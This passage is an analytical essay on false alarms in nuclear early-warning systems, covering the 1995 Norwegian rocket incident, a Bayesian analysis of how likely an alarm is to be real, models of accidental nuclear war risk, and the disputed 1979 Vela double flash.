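The alarm of 25 January 1995 arose from a real rocket detected by a working radar. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a Black Brant XII from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the aurora. The rocket was larger than those usually launched there, and it climbed to more than 1,400 km. The Russian radar at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk, detected it, and it looked like a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea.

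Norway had told Moscow in December about the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The small number of missiles was not reassuring, because Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single missile, which would explode high above the country and blind its radars with an electromagnetic pulse.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on, and he conferred with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. By most accounts, the alarm ended within about eight minutes, when radar tracking showed the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, as the scientists had planned. Some reports say submarine crews went to a higher state of readiness, but no public document confirms this.

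Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Writers who treat the event as a near-disaster rely on that statement and on the short time available for a decision. Hoffman reported the event in *The Washington Post* in 1998 as a sign that Cold War habits had survived in both countries. Others, including Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet arms negotiator, and Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, think the danger has been exaggerated. Relations with Washington were fairly good, there was only one rocket, and the system had worked as designed, alerting leaders and continuing to track. Yeltsin was also in the middle of an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to appear in command.

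Yeltsin's statement is good evidence that the warning reached him, but it does little to show that he believed it. A president's briefcase can be active without him being about to order a launch. The alarm still exposed a dangerous gap, because forwarding one letter could have prevented it. Norway and Russia improved their procedures for launch notices. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

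### Which checks worked

| Alarm | What went wrong | How long it lasted | How far up it went | Forces that reacted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Probably minutes | NORAD's deputy commander | None known | Khrushchev's visit to New York, then analysis of the echoes |
| 28 October 1962 | Test tape and a passing satellite | Minutes | National command post | None known | No explosion at the predicted time |
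| 23 May 1967 | Solar radio noise taken for jamming | Hours at most | Senior commanders, perhaps higher | Extra aircraft prepared for launch | A report from solar forecasters |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack on live displays | Under six minutes | Threat assessment conference | Ten fighters and the president's command aircraft | Satellites and radars showed no launch |
| 3 June 1980 | Failed chip in message equipment | Minutes, though some forces reacted for longer | Threat assessment conference, possibly Brzezinski | Bomber and tanker crews, two command aircraft | Direct sensor data, telephone calls and inconsistent numbers |
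| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight on high cloud | About a quarter of an hour | Petrov's superiors, perhaps the General Staff | None known | Petrov's judgement, then clear radars |
| 25 January 1995 | Launch notice did not reach the radar crew | About eight minutes | Yeltsin | Disputed | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

Data from a second sensor gave the strongest evidence that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false, and eventually confirmed Petrov's guess that the 1983 alarm was false too. This check worked in the American cases because some data reached the command posts without passing through the faulty equipment. It would not have helped in 1995, because the rocket was real and a second sensor would also have detected it.

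Telephone calls helped when the person at the other end had different information. When Strategic Air Command called NORAD in June 1980, it learned that the sensor data contradicted its own display. In 1967, solar forecasters could explain the alarm using information that radar operators did not have. The apparent size of an attack was a much less reliable guide to whether it was real. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, but Russian officers had a theory that made a single rocket alarming. The simulated attack of 1979 was convincingly large because its designers had based it on their understanding of Soviet war plans.

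Waiting exposed the false alarm in every case that depended on it. The expected explosion did not occur in 1962, radar screens stayed empty in 1983, and the rocket's path proved harmless in 1995. A submarine missile fired from close range, or a policy of launching on warning, does more to remove waiting as a check than to remove any other.

The record behind these comparisons is incomplete. Most of it is American, because scholars could request Carter administration documents, and even those are heavily redacted. Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts, but few details are public. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely mainly on memoirs and interviews, and no comparable Chinese case is known. An alarm that an operator dismissed at the console would usually leave no public trace.

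No publicly documented false alarm of missile attack was caused by modern machine learning. The faults in the American cases were often obvious enough for people to notice, such as a number that changed erratically or an attack that appeared on one display but not another. A trained classifier that mistook sunlight for a missile could send the same plausible track to every command post, so officers could not detect the error by comparing displays.

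## The probability that an alarm is real

Officers eventually recognised each of the documented false alarms, but an officer has to judge a new warning before knowing how it will end. The officer needs the probability that an attack is under way, given the sensor data. That probability can be tiny even when the sensors rarely produce false alarms, because attacks are far rarer than false alarms.

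### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of attack after the signal = odds of attack before the signal × likelihood ratio

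The odds of an attack before the signal come from the base rate, which is how often attacks occur. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is not.

This example uses invented inputs, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the probability of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack every 1,140 years. The satellites raise an alarm with probability 0.99 if there is an attack and 0.0001 if there is not, which means roughly one false alarm a year. For the radars, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.001, or about nine false alarms a year.

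The satellites' likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900. A satellite alarm therefore raises the odds of an attack from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1,000. About 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false, even though the satellites catch 99 per cent of attacks. The same arithmetic helps explain how crews could face 1,200 false tracks for every real event.

The radars' likelihood ratio is 950. If the two sensors err independently, an officer can multiply their ratios, and an alarm from both raises the probability of an attack to about 48 per cent. The probability is close to even because 10 million hours should include one attack, which will probably trigger both sensors, and one hour in which both raise false alarms by coincidence.

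If the radars detect nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.005 per cent. The radars would miss a real attack only 5 per cent of the time, so detecting nothing divides the odds by about 20. This applies only after real missiles would have had time to rise above the radars' horizon.

Now suppose that a fault in shared equipment can trigger both alarms together, and that this happens about once every 11 years, a probability of 0.00001 in any hour. In 10 million hours, the fault will cause about 100 double alarms, coincidence will cause one, and an attack will cause one. The probability that a double alarm is real drops from 48 per cent to about 1 per cent.

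Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US secretary of defense, made the same point without numbers in 1987. According to the summary in *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), he thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a failure mode. Two shared faults caused American displays to show false attacks within seven months of each other, in 1979 and 1980.

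### Why a crisis makes the same signal more dangerous

A crisis makes an attack more likely even before any alarm sounds. Suppose the probability rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000 per hour. That still implies less than a 1 per cent chance of attack during a month-long crisis, but it changes every result.

| Alarm | Probability of attack in calm times | Probability of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
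| Satellites only | 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Satellites and radars, errors independent | 48 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Satellites and radars, shared fault possible | 1 per cent | 48 per cent |

The sensors are just as reliable in the crisis column, and a failed chip would produce the same display. But a leader who would have had good reason to dismiss the double alarm in calm times now faces a 48 per cent probability that it is real. Mistakes about the base rate also change the result. If he overestimates the danger of attack by a factor of ten, he will put the probability at 90 per cent.

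American procedure may have made this worse. Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes his account and relies on it in its model. Under such a rule, intelligence of a crisis and a single satellite alarm, even a false one, would together produce high confidence, although in the worked example that combination means only a 9 per cent chance of attack. The rule gives a crisis, which multiplies the odds of attack by 100, the same weight as a radar detection, which multiplies them by 950.

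Blair also reported that NORAD feared sabotage enough to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. A broken sensor could therefore have helped confirm a false alarm from a working one. His account describes the Cold War, and it is not publicly known whether either practice survives. Russian procedure may have a similar weakness. A Russian study quoted by Barrett and colleagues describes attack signals that rely on radar data alone, though with stricter criteria for identifying targets.

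### What a better classifier can and cannot improve

A classifier that removed nine in ten of the satellites' false alarms without discarding any real ones would raise the probability that a satellite alarm is real in calm times from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If the sensors are independent, it would raise the probability that a double alarm is real from 48 to 90 per cent.

With the shared fault, the probability that a double alarm is real rises only from 0.92 to 0.93 per cent, because the fault causes nearly all the false double alarms and the classifier doesn't prevent it. However accurate the sensors become, a fault with a probability of 1 in 100,000 limits the likelihood ratio of a double alarm to 100,000. Engineers can raise that limit only by making the fault rarer or by giving officers a way to detect it, such as a direct line to the radar site.

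A classifier could also make a double alarm less likely to be real. If it processed both infrared and radar data, some of its errors would trigger both alarms. Doubling the probability of a shared fault would halve the odds that a double alarm was real, and might cancel the benefit of removing thousands of false tracks. An officer who noticed only the drop in false tracks would probably trust the system more.

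### Thresholds and the cost of each error

Whether to act on a warning depends on the probability that it is real and on how much harm each kind of error would do. Acting makes sense if the expected harm from ignoring the warning is greater than the expected harm from acting on it. If F is the harm from acting on a false warning and M is the harm from ignoring a real one, this is true when the probability of attack is above F ÷ (F + M).

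For soldiers near a shelter, M is much larger than F. If ignoring a real missile is 10,000 times as bad as taking shelter for nothing, they should take shelter whenever the probability is above 0.01 per cent. A decision to launch nuclear missiles is different, because a country that waits may lose its silo-based missiles but its submarines should survive to retaliate, whereas launching by mistake starts a nuclear war. If launching by mistake is 20 times as bad as waiting through a real attack, a leader should launch only if the probability of a real attack is above about 95 per cent. People will disagree about the factor of 20, and many would argue for a much larger one.

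With that threshold, the decision can depend entirely on whether the leader assumes the sensors are independent. In the crisis example, a leader who assumed this would put the probability that the alarm is real at 99 per cent and launch, while one who allowed for the shared fault would put it at 48 per cent and wait.

By the same reasoning, weaker evidence is enough to justify reporting an event as the base rate rises, so lowering the reporting threshold in a crisis is a sensible way to avoid missing an attack. But a lower threshold also produces more false alarms, at the time when leaders are most likely to believe them.

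The base rate also helps to justify "assured" warning, the theatre doctrine that puts speed ahead of certainty. If a region has one hostile launch every 1,000 hours (about six weeks), about 91 per cent of alarms from the satellites in the example would be real, even without radar confirmation. Strategic warning lacks this advantage because attacks on North America are extremely rare.

A theatre report can therefore be good enough for its intended users but not for a nuclear commander. Hayes notes that American ground stations overseas can feed warnings directly into Link 16, a tactical data network. He argues that this speeds up local defence but creates more points where a mistaken report could influence both conventional and nuclear decisions. The danger would be greatest in a regional war with a nuclear-armed state, where an air-defence crew and officers watching for nuclear escalation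 might both be interested in the same launch report.

### The American conference record

The best public figures for the American base rate of alarms are in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), a master's thesis by Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant. The thesis contains annual counts for 1977 to 1983, which Marsh obtained from NORAD.

| Year | Routine missile conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
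|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. None of these concerned a real attack. By 1983 officers were holding about five conferences on possible threats a week, so any one of them was very weak evidence of an attack. Threat assessment conferences were much rarer, but at the base rate in the worked example, the chance that one concerned a real attack would still have been only about 0.1 per cent.

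Marsh attributed the sixfold rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors that needed testing and calibration, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for calling a conference. She criticised two researchers, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, for counting all these conferences as false alarms in a model of accidental war. There were 255 false alarms in 1983 by their definition and none by hers.

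The warning procedure may have become safer after 1980, but the zeros for those years do not show that the equipment failed less often. Marsh wrote that NORAD's commander had changed his procedure and would probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm a launch. An event that led to a threat assessment conference in 1980 might therefore not have led to one in 1983.

Marsh treated all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms in which the sensor site had no sign of a launch, which is wrong for at least two of them. A radar did report the falling rocket body of October 1979, and the Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that NORAD had chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so later researchers have had to use the same seven years of data.

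### Marsh's estimate of one accident in 20,000 years

Marsh used the six conferences to calculate a rate of about one false alarm a year. If the United States launched on evidence from a single type of sensor, a president could face a decision to launch on a false alarm that often. She called this policy "launch on warning" and thought it far too risky.

Marsh used "launch under attack" for a policy that required dual phenomenology. An accidental launch under this policy would require a false infrared alarm and a false radar alarm to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch order. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms occur at random once a year, the chance that another follows within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.005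 per cent. She concluded that such an accident would happen about once every 19,467 years.

For submarine missiles, the window is only nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years. They look safer because their shorter flight leaves less time for a coincidence, but the president also has less time to think and to discover a mistake. By Marsh's own timetable, a president who insisted on radar confirmation of a submarine missile would have at most 2.5 minutes to decide, and possibly none.

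Her figures are reasonable estimates of how often two independent sensors would fail together. They don't reliably show how often a false alarm might lead to war, because she assumed that false alarms were independent and excluded human error and sabotage from her model. A shared fault that triggered false alarms in both types of sensor once a century would be almost 200 times as frequent as the coincidence she calculated. She should have recognized this risk, since the best-known alarms in her data came from a simulation and a failed chip, not from random sensor errors.

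### Models of how a leader should interpret an alarm

*Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) models the decision as well as the sensors. It compares four policies for responding to a warning, including launching under attack and waiting for the first impact. In its model, a mistaken American launch after a false alarm was a much larger risk than a failure to report a real attack. But the probabilities were meant only to illustrate the method, and the paper calls them "deliberately arbitrary". *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) points out that the finding may therefore have no meaning for the real world.

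Elisabeth Paté-Cornell then worked with Paul Fischbeck on how a president should interpret a warning. Their *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* separates a president's uncertainty about whether an attack is under way from his uncertainty about the true probabilities of attacks, missed signals and false alerts. The evidence for these probabilities is so thin that Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck call them "fuzzy".

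In a model published in 1995, the president starts with a range of possible attack rates instead of a single number and updates it with Bayes' rule. According to Baum, the 1995 paper suggested that after the Cold War an attack might have become unlikely compared with a false alarm. In that case, a president who did not reason this way could give an alarm too much weight.

The worked example shows why the second kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose a president thinks it equally likely that the shared fault exists and that it does not. After a double alarm in calm times, the chance of an attack is then about 2 per cent. Simply averaging the answers for the two cases, 48 per cent without the fault and 1 per cent with it, would wrongly give about 25 per cent. A double alarm is much more common if the fault exists, so the alarm is itself strong evidence of the fault.

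This approach is a good guide to how a president should think, but it does not provide the numbers he would need. It also assumes he can reason like a careful statistician, which is hard for someone who has been woken at night and told he has a few minutes to decide.

### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false warning. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. For each type of false alarm, they multiplied its yearly rate by the probability that officers would pass it to the national leader and the probability that the leader would launch. They then added the results.

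Most inputs are ranges, and a computer drew 10,000 combinations of values from them. The alarm rates come from Marsh's table and apply to both countries. The yearly chance of a crisis ranges from 0 to 6 per cent. The most likely value, 2 per cent, corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. A crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

In this model, an alarm from one type of sensor during a crisis could be as serious as a confirmed one if officers do not resolve it in time. At the 1983 rate, a 20-day crisis would include about 14 conferences on possible threats. If officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, they have about a 1 per cent chance of still being unsure after 16 minutes. For a missile from a nearby submarine, the time available may be close to zero, so they will almost always still be unsure when it runs out. Submarine missiles therefore contribute heavily to the risk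 in this model, unlike in Marsh's.

The probability that a leader would launch is the weakest input. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues list one relevant case from calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then adjusted for that one case, which gave an average of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so they kept the full range there, which gave an average of one in two. These averages are high because the method assigns high values to events with almost no data, and nobody has evidence that leaders would launch in response to a third or a half of such warnings.

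| Assumption | Average yearly probability | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken launch is possible at any time | 2 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 0.02 to 7 per cent |
| A mistaken launch is possible only in a crisis | 1 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.001 to 5 per cent |

The first range spans a factor of 350 and the second a factor of 5,000. Barrett and colleagues checked their averages against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war occurred. That record is hard to reconcile statistically with a yearly probability above about 8 per cent, so it is consistent with their averages. The test is weak because the record is also consistent with much lower probabilities.

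The average of 2 per cent from Barrett and colleagues is almost 400 times Marsh's estimate for intercontinental missiles, although both used the same conference data. Marsh required two independent false alarms to coincide. Barrett and colleagues treated each threat assessment conference as an alarm that a second sensor had already confirmed, while Marsh had written that no such confirmation took place. Marsh's estimate is too low if shared faults matter, and the 2 per cent figure may be too high if most of these alarms had little chance of reaching a president.

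Their method also has the odd consequence that fewer false alarms in the past would barely lower the estimated risk. They estimated the chance that an alarm would reach a leader partly from the number of past alarms that had not. In a simplified version of the calculation, one harmless alarm a year for 37 years implies that an alarm will reach a leader about once every 39 years. With half as many alarms over the same period, the estimate would be once every 41 years. This is because each alarm that officers stopped counts as evidence that they can stop the next one, so a record with fewer alarms provides less of that evidence. Halving the number of future alarms while the past record stayed the same would halve the estimated risk.

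Barrett and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits of their analysis. They used alarm data that were already 30 years old, assumed that Russia's system worked like the American one, and based their crisis rate mostly on the Cold War. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

Comparisons between policies are probably more reliable than the totals, because both sides of each comparison use the same doubtful inputs. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If both instead took their forces off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. Longer warning times help most in this model because they give officers a chance to resolve an alarm.

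### Other estimates

Martin Hellman, an American engineer, estimated in 2008 that the yearly probability of nuclear war resulting from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis was 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. He put the risk from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues noted that this was close to their median for false alarms alone. The agreement does not strongly support either figure, because Barrett's team took their crisis rate from Hellman and both estimates depend on guesses about how leaders would behave.

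Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) also uses Bayesian reasoning, in this case to look back at the Cold War, because there are too few data for ordinary statistics. According to Baum, Lundgren calculated a 61 per cent chance of nuclear war in that period. He put the risk from the Cuban missile crisis at 21.3 per cent, using the personal estimates of President Kennedy and his national security adviser. Many other inputs were Lundgren's own judgements, and he gave no ranges. The total also includes crises and conventional wars that could have escalated, so it does not measure the danger from false alarms alone.

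Later work has focused more on the structure of the problem than on the missing data. In a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Barrett used fault trees to set out three routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. He found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by Blum and Paté-Cornell, models an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to alert a leader at once or wait for more evidence. Their model allows for correlated signals, so an analyst need not count two reports from a common source as separate confirmations.

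## How satellites recognise a nuclear flash, and the disputed flash of 1979

A government that waits for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates needs sensors that can recognise one. From space, the most distinctive sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is its light, which usually peaks twice within about a second. On 22 September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash from somewhere over the southern oceans. Specialists still disagree whether a bomb caused it.

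### Why a nuclear fireball flashes twice

Specialists call the two peaks of light, with the minimum between them, a double flash. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a reanalysis published in 2017, describe how it forms. (Christopher Wright is an Australian academic, and Lars-Erik De Geer is a retired Swedish defence researcher who also worked for the test-ban organisation in Vienna.)

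Within a microsecond of detonation, the bomb becomes a plasma at about 10 million degrees. Its X-rays heat the nearest air to about a million degrees, and this air and the remains of the bomb form the first fireball. The expanding fireball drives a shock front, a thin shell of compressed air so hot that it glows. The shell gets brighter while its growth outweighs its cooling, then fades once the cooling dominates.

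The shell is opaque at this stage and blocks light from the much hotter gas inside. As the shell cools further, it becomes transparent and the light escapes. The brightness rises to a second peak, with the visible gas at about 6,000 degrees, roughly the temperature of the sun's surface, and then falls as the fireball cools. The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 per cent of the energy in the flash.

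The timing depends on how much energy enters the air, not on how the bomb produced it, so a fission bomb and a thermonuclear bomb of the same yield have their minimum and second peak at the same times. Larger bombs take longer to go through each stage. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), the standard American handbook by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, gives this formula for explosions in the lower atmosphere:

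time of second maximum in seconds = 0.0417 × W^0.44

W is the yield in kilotons of TNT. The second maximum comes after about 42 milliseconds for 1 kiloton and 316 milliseconds for 100 kilotons. The minimum comes at roughly a tenth of that time, or about 4 milliseconds for 1 kiloton and 30 milliseconds for 100 kilotons.

Analysts can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the yield from the time of the second maximum. For example, a second maximum at 53 milliseconds implies about 1.7 kilotons. Misreading the time by 10 per cent changes the estimate by about 24 per cent, and the second maximum is a less reliable guide below 100 kilotons. Analysts therefore make separate estimates from the time of the minimum, the width of the dip and the total energy. Checking whether these agree is a demanding test of whether the flash was nuclear, because a flash with another cause would have to match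 a nuclear explosion in several ways at once.

### What the satellites measure

A bhangmeter is a light sensor that records the brightness of a flash over time to recognise a double flash. It takes no picture and cannot by itself show where the light came from. It starts recording when the light is bright enough and rising fast enough. The samples are close together at first and further apart later, so one record can cover a first pulse of about a millisecond and a second pulse of several hundred milliseconds.

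Sunlight reflected from the Earth can be far brighter than the flash, so the electronics cancel the steady background until recording starts. If the background changes after that, perhaps because the satellite is turning, the change appears in the record as if it were part of the flash. Much of the dispute about the 1979 flash depends on this effect.

The United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions, called Vela, in 1963. Lightning, cosmic particles and direct sunlight triggered their optical sensors (bhangmeters) hundreds of thousands of times, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), a collection of declassified studies. Almost none of these signals looked like nuclear explosions. Before September 1979, Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes, and other data had confirmed that all of them came from nuclear explosions.

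The Vela satellites also carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. These work best for explosions in space, where there is no air to absorb the radiation or form the shock front that produces a normal double flash. An explosion near the ground does produce the double flash, but the air stops nearly all of this radiation before it reaches a satellite, so a lack of X-rays is no evidence against a low explosion.

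An electromagnetic pulse sensor can add independent evidence about a low-altitude explosion. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules, and these electrons emit a brief burst of radio waves as they move. Lightning also emits radio waves, but it does not produce a nuclear double flash, so a radio burst with the right shape at the same moment as the flash would be much stronger evidence than either signal alone. The evidence is only partly independent if both sensors are on one satellite, since they may share its power supply, clock and memory.

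### The present American system

The current network is the US Nuclear Detonation Detection System. GPS satellites carry optical, X-ray and electromagnetic-pulse sensors for the network alongside their navigation equipment, and some other satellites also carry sensors. GPS satellites orbit at about 20,000 km, where a flash appears about 30 times as bright as it did from the Vela satellites' altitude of 110,000 km.

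More importantly, several GPS satellites can see any given place on Earth at the same time. Light from an explosion reaches the nearest satellite first, and software can calculate the location from the differences in arrival time. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond. A particle that strikes one satellite cannot produce matching signals at the others, so this method also removes many false alarms.

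Hayes describes the ground processing only briefly, because Strategic Command withheld most of the details. A fixed system called the Integrated Correlation and Display System processes the data and sends out reports, but the censors removed the description of their contents. Strategic Command rates detonation coverage on the same green, yellow and red scale as infrared and radar coverage, but a green rating doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

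The instruction requires officers to assess every reported detonation, even if they have already judged earlier missile launches or detonations to be real. NORAD's commander assesses reports for North America, regional commanders assess those for their own areas, and Strategic Command covers explosions in space and any command that cannot do its own assessment. The rule matters because one confirmed explosion makes the next report much easier to believe, and a false report could then lead leaders to think an enemy has hit another city or country. The public text does not specify what evidence an assessment requires.

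### The signal of 22 September 1979

Vela 6911 had been in orbit for ten years, longer than its designers intended, when it recorded a double flash at 00:53 Greenwich time. Technicians of the Air Force Technical Applications Center found the signal during a routine readout in Florida. The flash could have come from anywhere in an area about 4,800 km across that included parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, southern Africa and Antarctica. It was about three in the morning there. The suspects were South Africa, which had apparently prepared for a nuclear test in 1977, and Israel, acting alone or together.

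Both of the satellite's bhangmeters recorded two pulses. The minimum came at 5 milliseconds and the second maximum at 53, and the separate yield estimates roughly agreed. Wright and De Geer, who plotted the curves from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *22 September 1979 Event Report Draft* (1979), think the signal fits an explosion of 1 to 2 kilotons.

No other satellite confirmed the flash. One Vela satellite could no longer point at the Earth, and the Air Force had stopped adjusting the spacing of the other three, which left gaps in coverage. Vela 6911's electromagnetic-pulse sensor had failed. Two DSP missile-warning satellites carried bhangmeters and could view part of the area, but neither recorded a flash, and a search of their infrared data found nothing convincing. An explosion could have been outside their view, or cloud could have dimmed it below their thresholds. These explanations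 are reasonable, but analysts still had only one kind of evidence from a single old satellite.

### The mismatch between the two sensors

In October 1979, President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the signal. In May 1980 they reported that it was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though they did not rule one out.

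The panel's best argument compared the readings of the two bhangmeters and did not depend on any theory about meteoroids. One sensor was more sensitive than the other, so their readings differed, but two sensors measuring the same distant light should always differ in the same way. If they read 20 and 10 at one moment, the second should read 10 whenever the first reads 20. The panel plotted one sensor's readings against the other's for 12 earlier explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded, and the points formed a narrow band. The first pulse of the 1979 flash lay inside the band, but the second lay outside it.

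A source close to the satellite could explain this. The sensors were about 30 cm apart, so a small object a few metres away would appear in a slightly different part of each sensor's view and could look brighter to one than to the other. That separation would make no difference to how bright an explosion 110,000 km away looked to each sensor.

The CIA had earlier asked Richard Garwin, a physicist and weapons designer on the panel, and two other scientists for a quick judgement. Burr and Cohen (2016) published the three scientists' findings in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, Garwin (2019) recalls telling the CIA it was too soon to say, but that he would bet two to one on an explosion. He abandoned that view after studying the plot of the two sensors and other unexplained signals. According to Wright and De Geer, one panel member said the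 group had begun at four to one in favour of an explosion and finished at four to one against.

By Bayes' rule, that change means the panel thought the new evidence was 16 times as probable without an explosion as with one. To justify such a figure from the mismatch, the panel needed two rates on which it had little data: how often a real nuclear flash would produce such a mismatch on a satellite of this age, and how often something else would produce a near-perfect double flash.

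### The zoo and the meteoroid

The Vela satellites had recorded other signals that nobody could explain, which analysts called the zoo. Published counts of these signals range from about 70 to several hundred, probably because people used different criteria. The panel suggested that the 1979 flash was one of them.

The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked fragments off its surface. The fastest fragments would have crossed the sensors' view first, reflecting sunlight in a short pulse. A slower cloud of debris would then have produced the long second pulse. The panel supported this explanation with data from Pioneer 10, a spacecraft sent to Jupiter. Its optical detector, which detected light from passing particles, had triggered about 100 times as often as its impact detector, which recorded punctures in thin steel. Debris from impacts elsewhere on the spacecraft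 might explain the difference.

| Feature | Earlier explosions | Zoo events | Flash of 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses | Two | Usually one, occasionally two | Two |
| Rise of first pulse | A fraction of a millisecond | Very fast, with a sharp peak | A fraction of a millisecond, but slower than a French test |
| Sensors agree on first pulse | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Sensors agree on second pulse | Yes, until the background changes | Rarely | No |
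| Total duration | Depends on yield | Under about 300 milliseconds | 380 milliseconds |

Several groups of government scientists and contractors tried to explain the signals with one or two meteoroids or fragments. One study found that a single fragment could reproduce both records if it was about a millimetre across, started about two metres from the satellite, moved away at one metre per second and turned slowly on two axes. The fragment also needed a tiny flat face to create the first pulse and a mark in the right place to account for the mismatch. The study described this as "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason". Another group calculated that two separate meteoroids would pass in the right way about once in a billion years.

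These results don't directly refute the panel's proposal that a cloud of debris caused the signal. Nobody has published a model of such a cloud that reproduces the signal, and Wright and De Geer argue that the satellite's shape makes this explanation unlikely. Vela 6911 had 26 sides, 24 of them covered in solar panels, and the sensors were on the side facing the Earth. Only an impact on one of the six neighbouring panels could have promptly thrown debris into their view. The heaviest fragments from a brittle panel fly straight out from its surface, so fragments from those six panels would have moved away from the sensors' view. The finer debris would consist of hundreds or thousands of particles, and there is no obvious reason for them to produce two separate pulses.

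Wright and De Geer also question the evidence from Pioneer. Debris could explain the difference between the two detectors only if the optical one responded to impacts by grains about 100,000 times lighter than those that could puncture the other's steel. Specialists on interplanetary dust doubted that the optical detector was recording real objects.

Later experiments partly supported the panel. In the 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories and the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory fired small particles at bhangmeter parts at several kilometres per second or more. The impacts produced flashes that resembled some of the zoo of unexplained signals from bhangmeters in orbit. Meteoroids therefore probably cause some of the zoo, although it is unclear how one impact inside a sensor's sunshade could trigger both sensors. But the impact flashes rose faster and peaked more sharply than the 1979 signal,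 which makes it harder to class that signal with the zoo.

Wright and De Geer overstate one part of this case, the rarity of dim, long zoo events. In their sample of 83 zoo events, 39 were roughly as bright as the 1979 flash or dimmer, and three lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If the two features are independent, the probability that a zoo event has both is 0.017. That is once in 59 events, or about once in 16 years at the recorded rate, rather than the once in 5,000 events, or almost 1,400 years of sensor operation, that they give. Such an event is therefore not surprising. Their stronger point is that no known zoo event showed two pulses on both sensors with the timing and brightness of a nuclear explosion.

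### An ageing satellite

If the flash was nuclear, something else must have caused the mismatch. G. H. Mauth of Sandia suggested in 1980 that changing background light had distorted the second pulse on the more sensitive bhangmeter. The satellite rotated once every 64 seconds, and the background normally began to affect the record 60 to 100 milliseconds after a trigger. In tests after September 1979, it sometimes did so after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. A disturbance that early could have distorted the whole second pulse while leaving most of the first intact.

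The panel's plot could not rule this out because it included the records of the 12 earlier explosions only up to the point where the background began to interfere. Its narrow band therefore showed how the sensors behaved before any disturbance. If the disturbance began unusually early during the 1979 flash, the second pulse would fall outside the band even if the flash was nuclear. In records of a French test in 1974, the two sensors also diverge after about 100 milliseconds.

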